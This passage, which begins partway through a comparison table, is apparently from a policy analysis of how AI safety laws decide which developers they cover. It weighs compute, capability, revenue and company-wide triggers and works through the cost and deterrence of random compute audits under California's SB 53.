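| Several triggers | A developer has to avoid all of them | Uncertainty, and the price of capability tests |
| Coverage by developer | Shrinking one model no longer removes it from the rules | None for firms below the company threshold |
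| Random audits below the line | False counting becomes riskier, but lawful avoidance doesn't | Staff time at the firms inspected |

California has a simple form of graduated duties. The California State Assembly describes the transparency report for developers with revenue below $500 million as less stringent. The report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not cover dangerous capabilities. This makes it easy to produce, but officials learn little about risk from it. A more useful first step might also require the compute total and the results of any dangerous-capability tests the developer has already run.

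The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its measured capabilities, number of users, scalability or access to tools. Warner's July bill uses capability alone, covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But the developer may have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law applies, and a superficial test could keep the model from being covered.

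The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let officials set capability or other thresholds by regulation. They could then respond to better training methods without waiting for new legislation, but developers would find it harder to plan. California's Department of Technology must consider this trade-off when it reviews the state's definitions each year, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are easier with a compute threshold than with a capability threshold.

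A rule that applied to whole companies would address the earlier example of the company that trained five capable models at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If its total spending on AI research brought it under the law, it would have to report on its most capable models whatever their size. Revenue is a less reliable trigger than spending, because a laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue. The rule would also need to exclude trivial models, or a large developer would have to write reports on hundreds of small experiments. A small firm with one dangerous model would still not have to report unless another trigger covered it.

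Large firms can also benefit from concern about small ones. In 2025 OpenAI opposed some state requirements, arguing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, who warned that OpenAI's later proposals for stricter rules could create a "moat" around established firms, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. Limiting the most expensive duties to large developers reduces this problem, and public money could pay for inspections of smaller ones.

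Suppose an authority inspects the computing records of 6 out of 60 developers below the threshold each year. At $300,000 per inspection, this would cost $1.8 million, which the authority could afford. But with a 10 per cent chance of an inspection, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter a false count that saves $10 million. If the authority inspected half of the developers that report totals just below the threshold, a fine of just over $20 million would deter them. California's current law, SB 53, imposes no fine on a developer with revenue below $500 million for lying about its compute.
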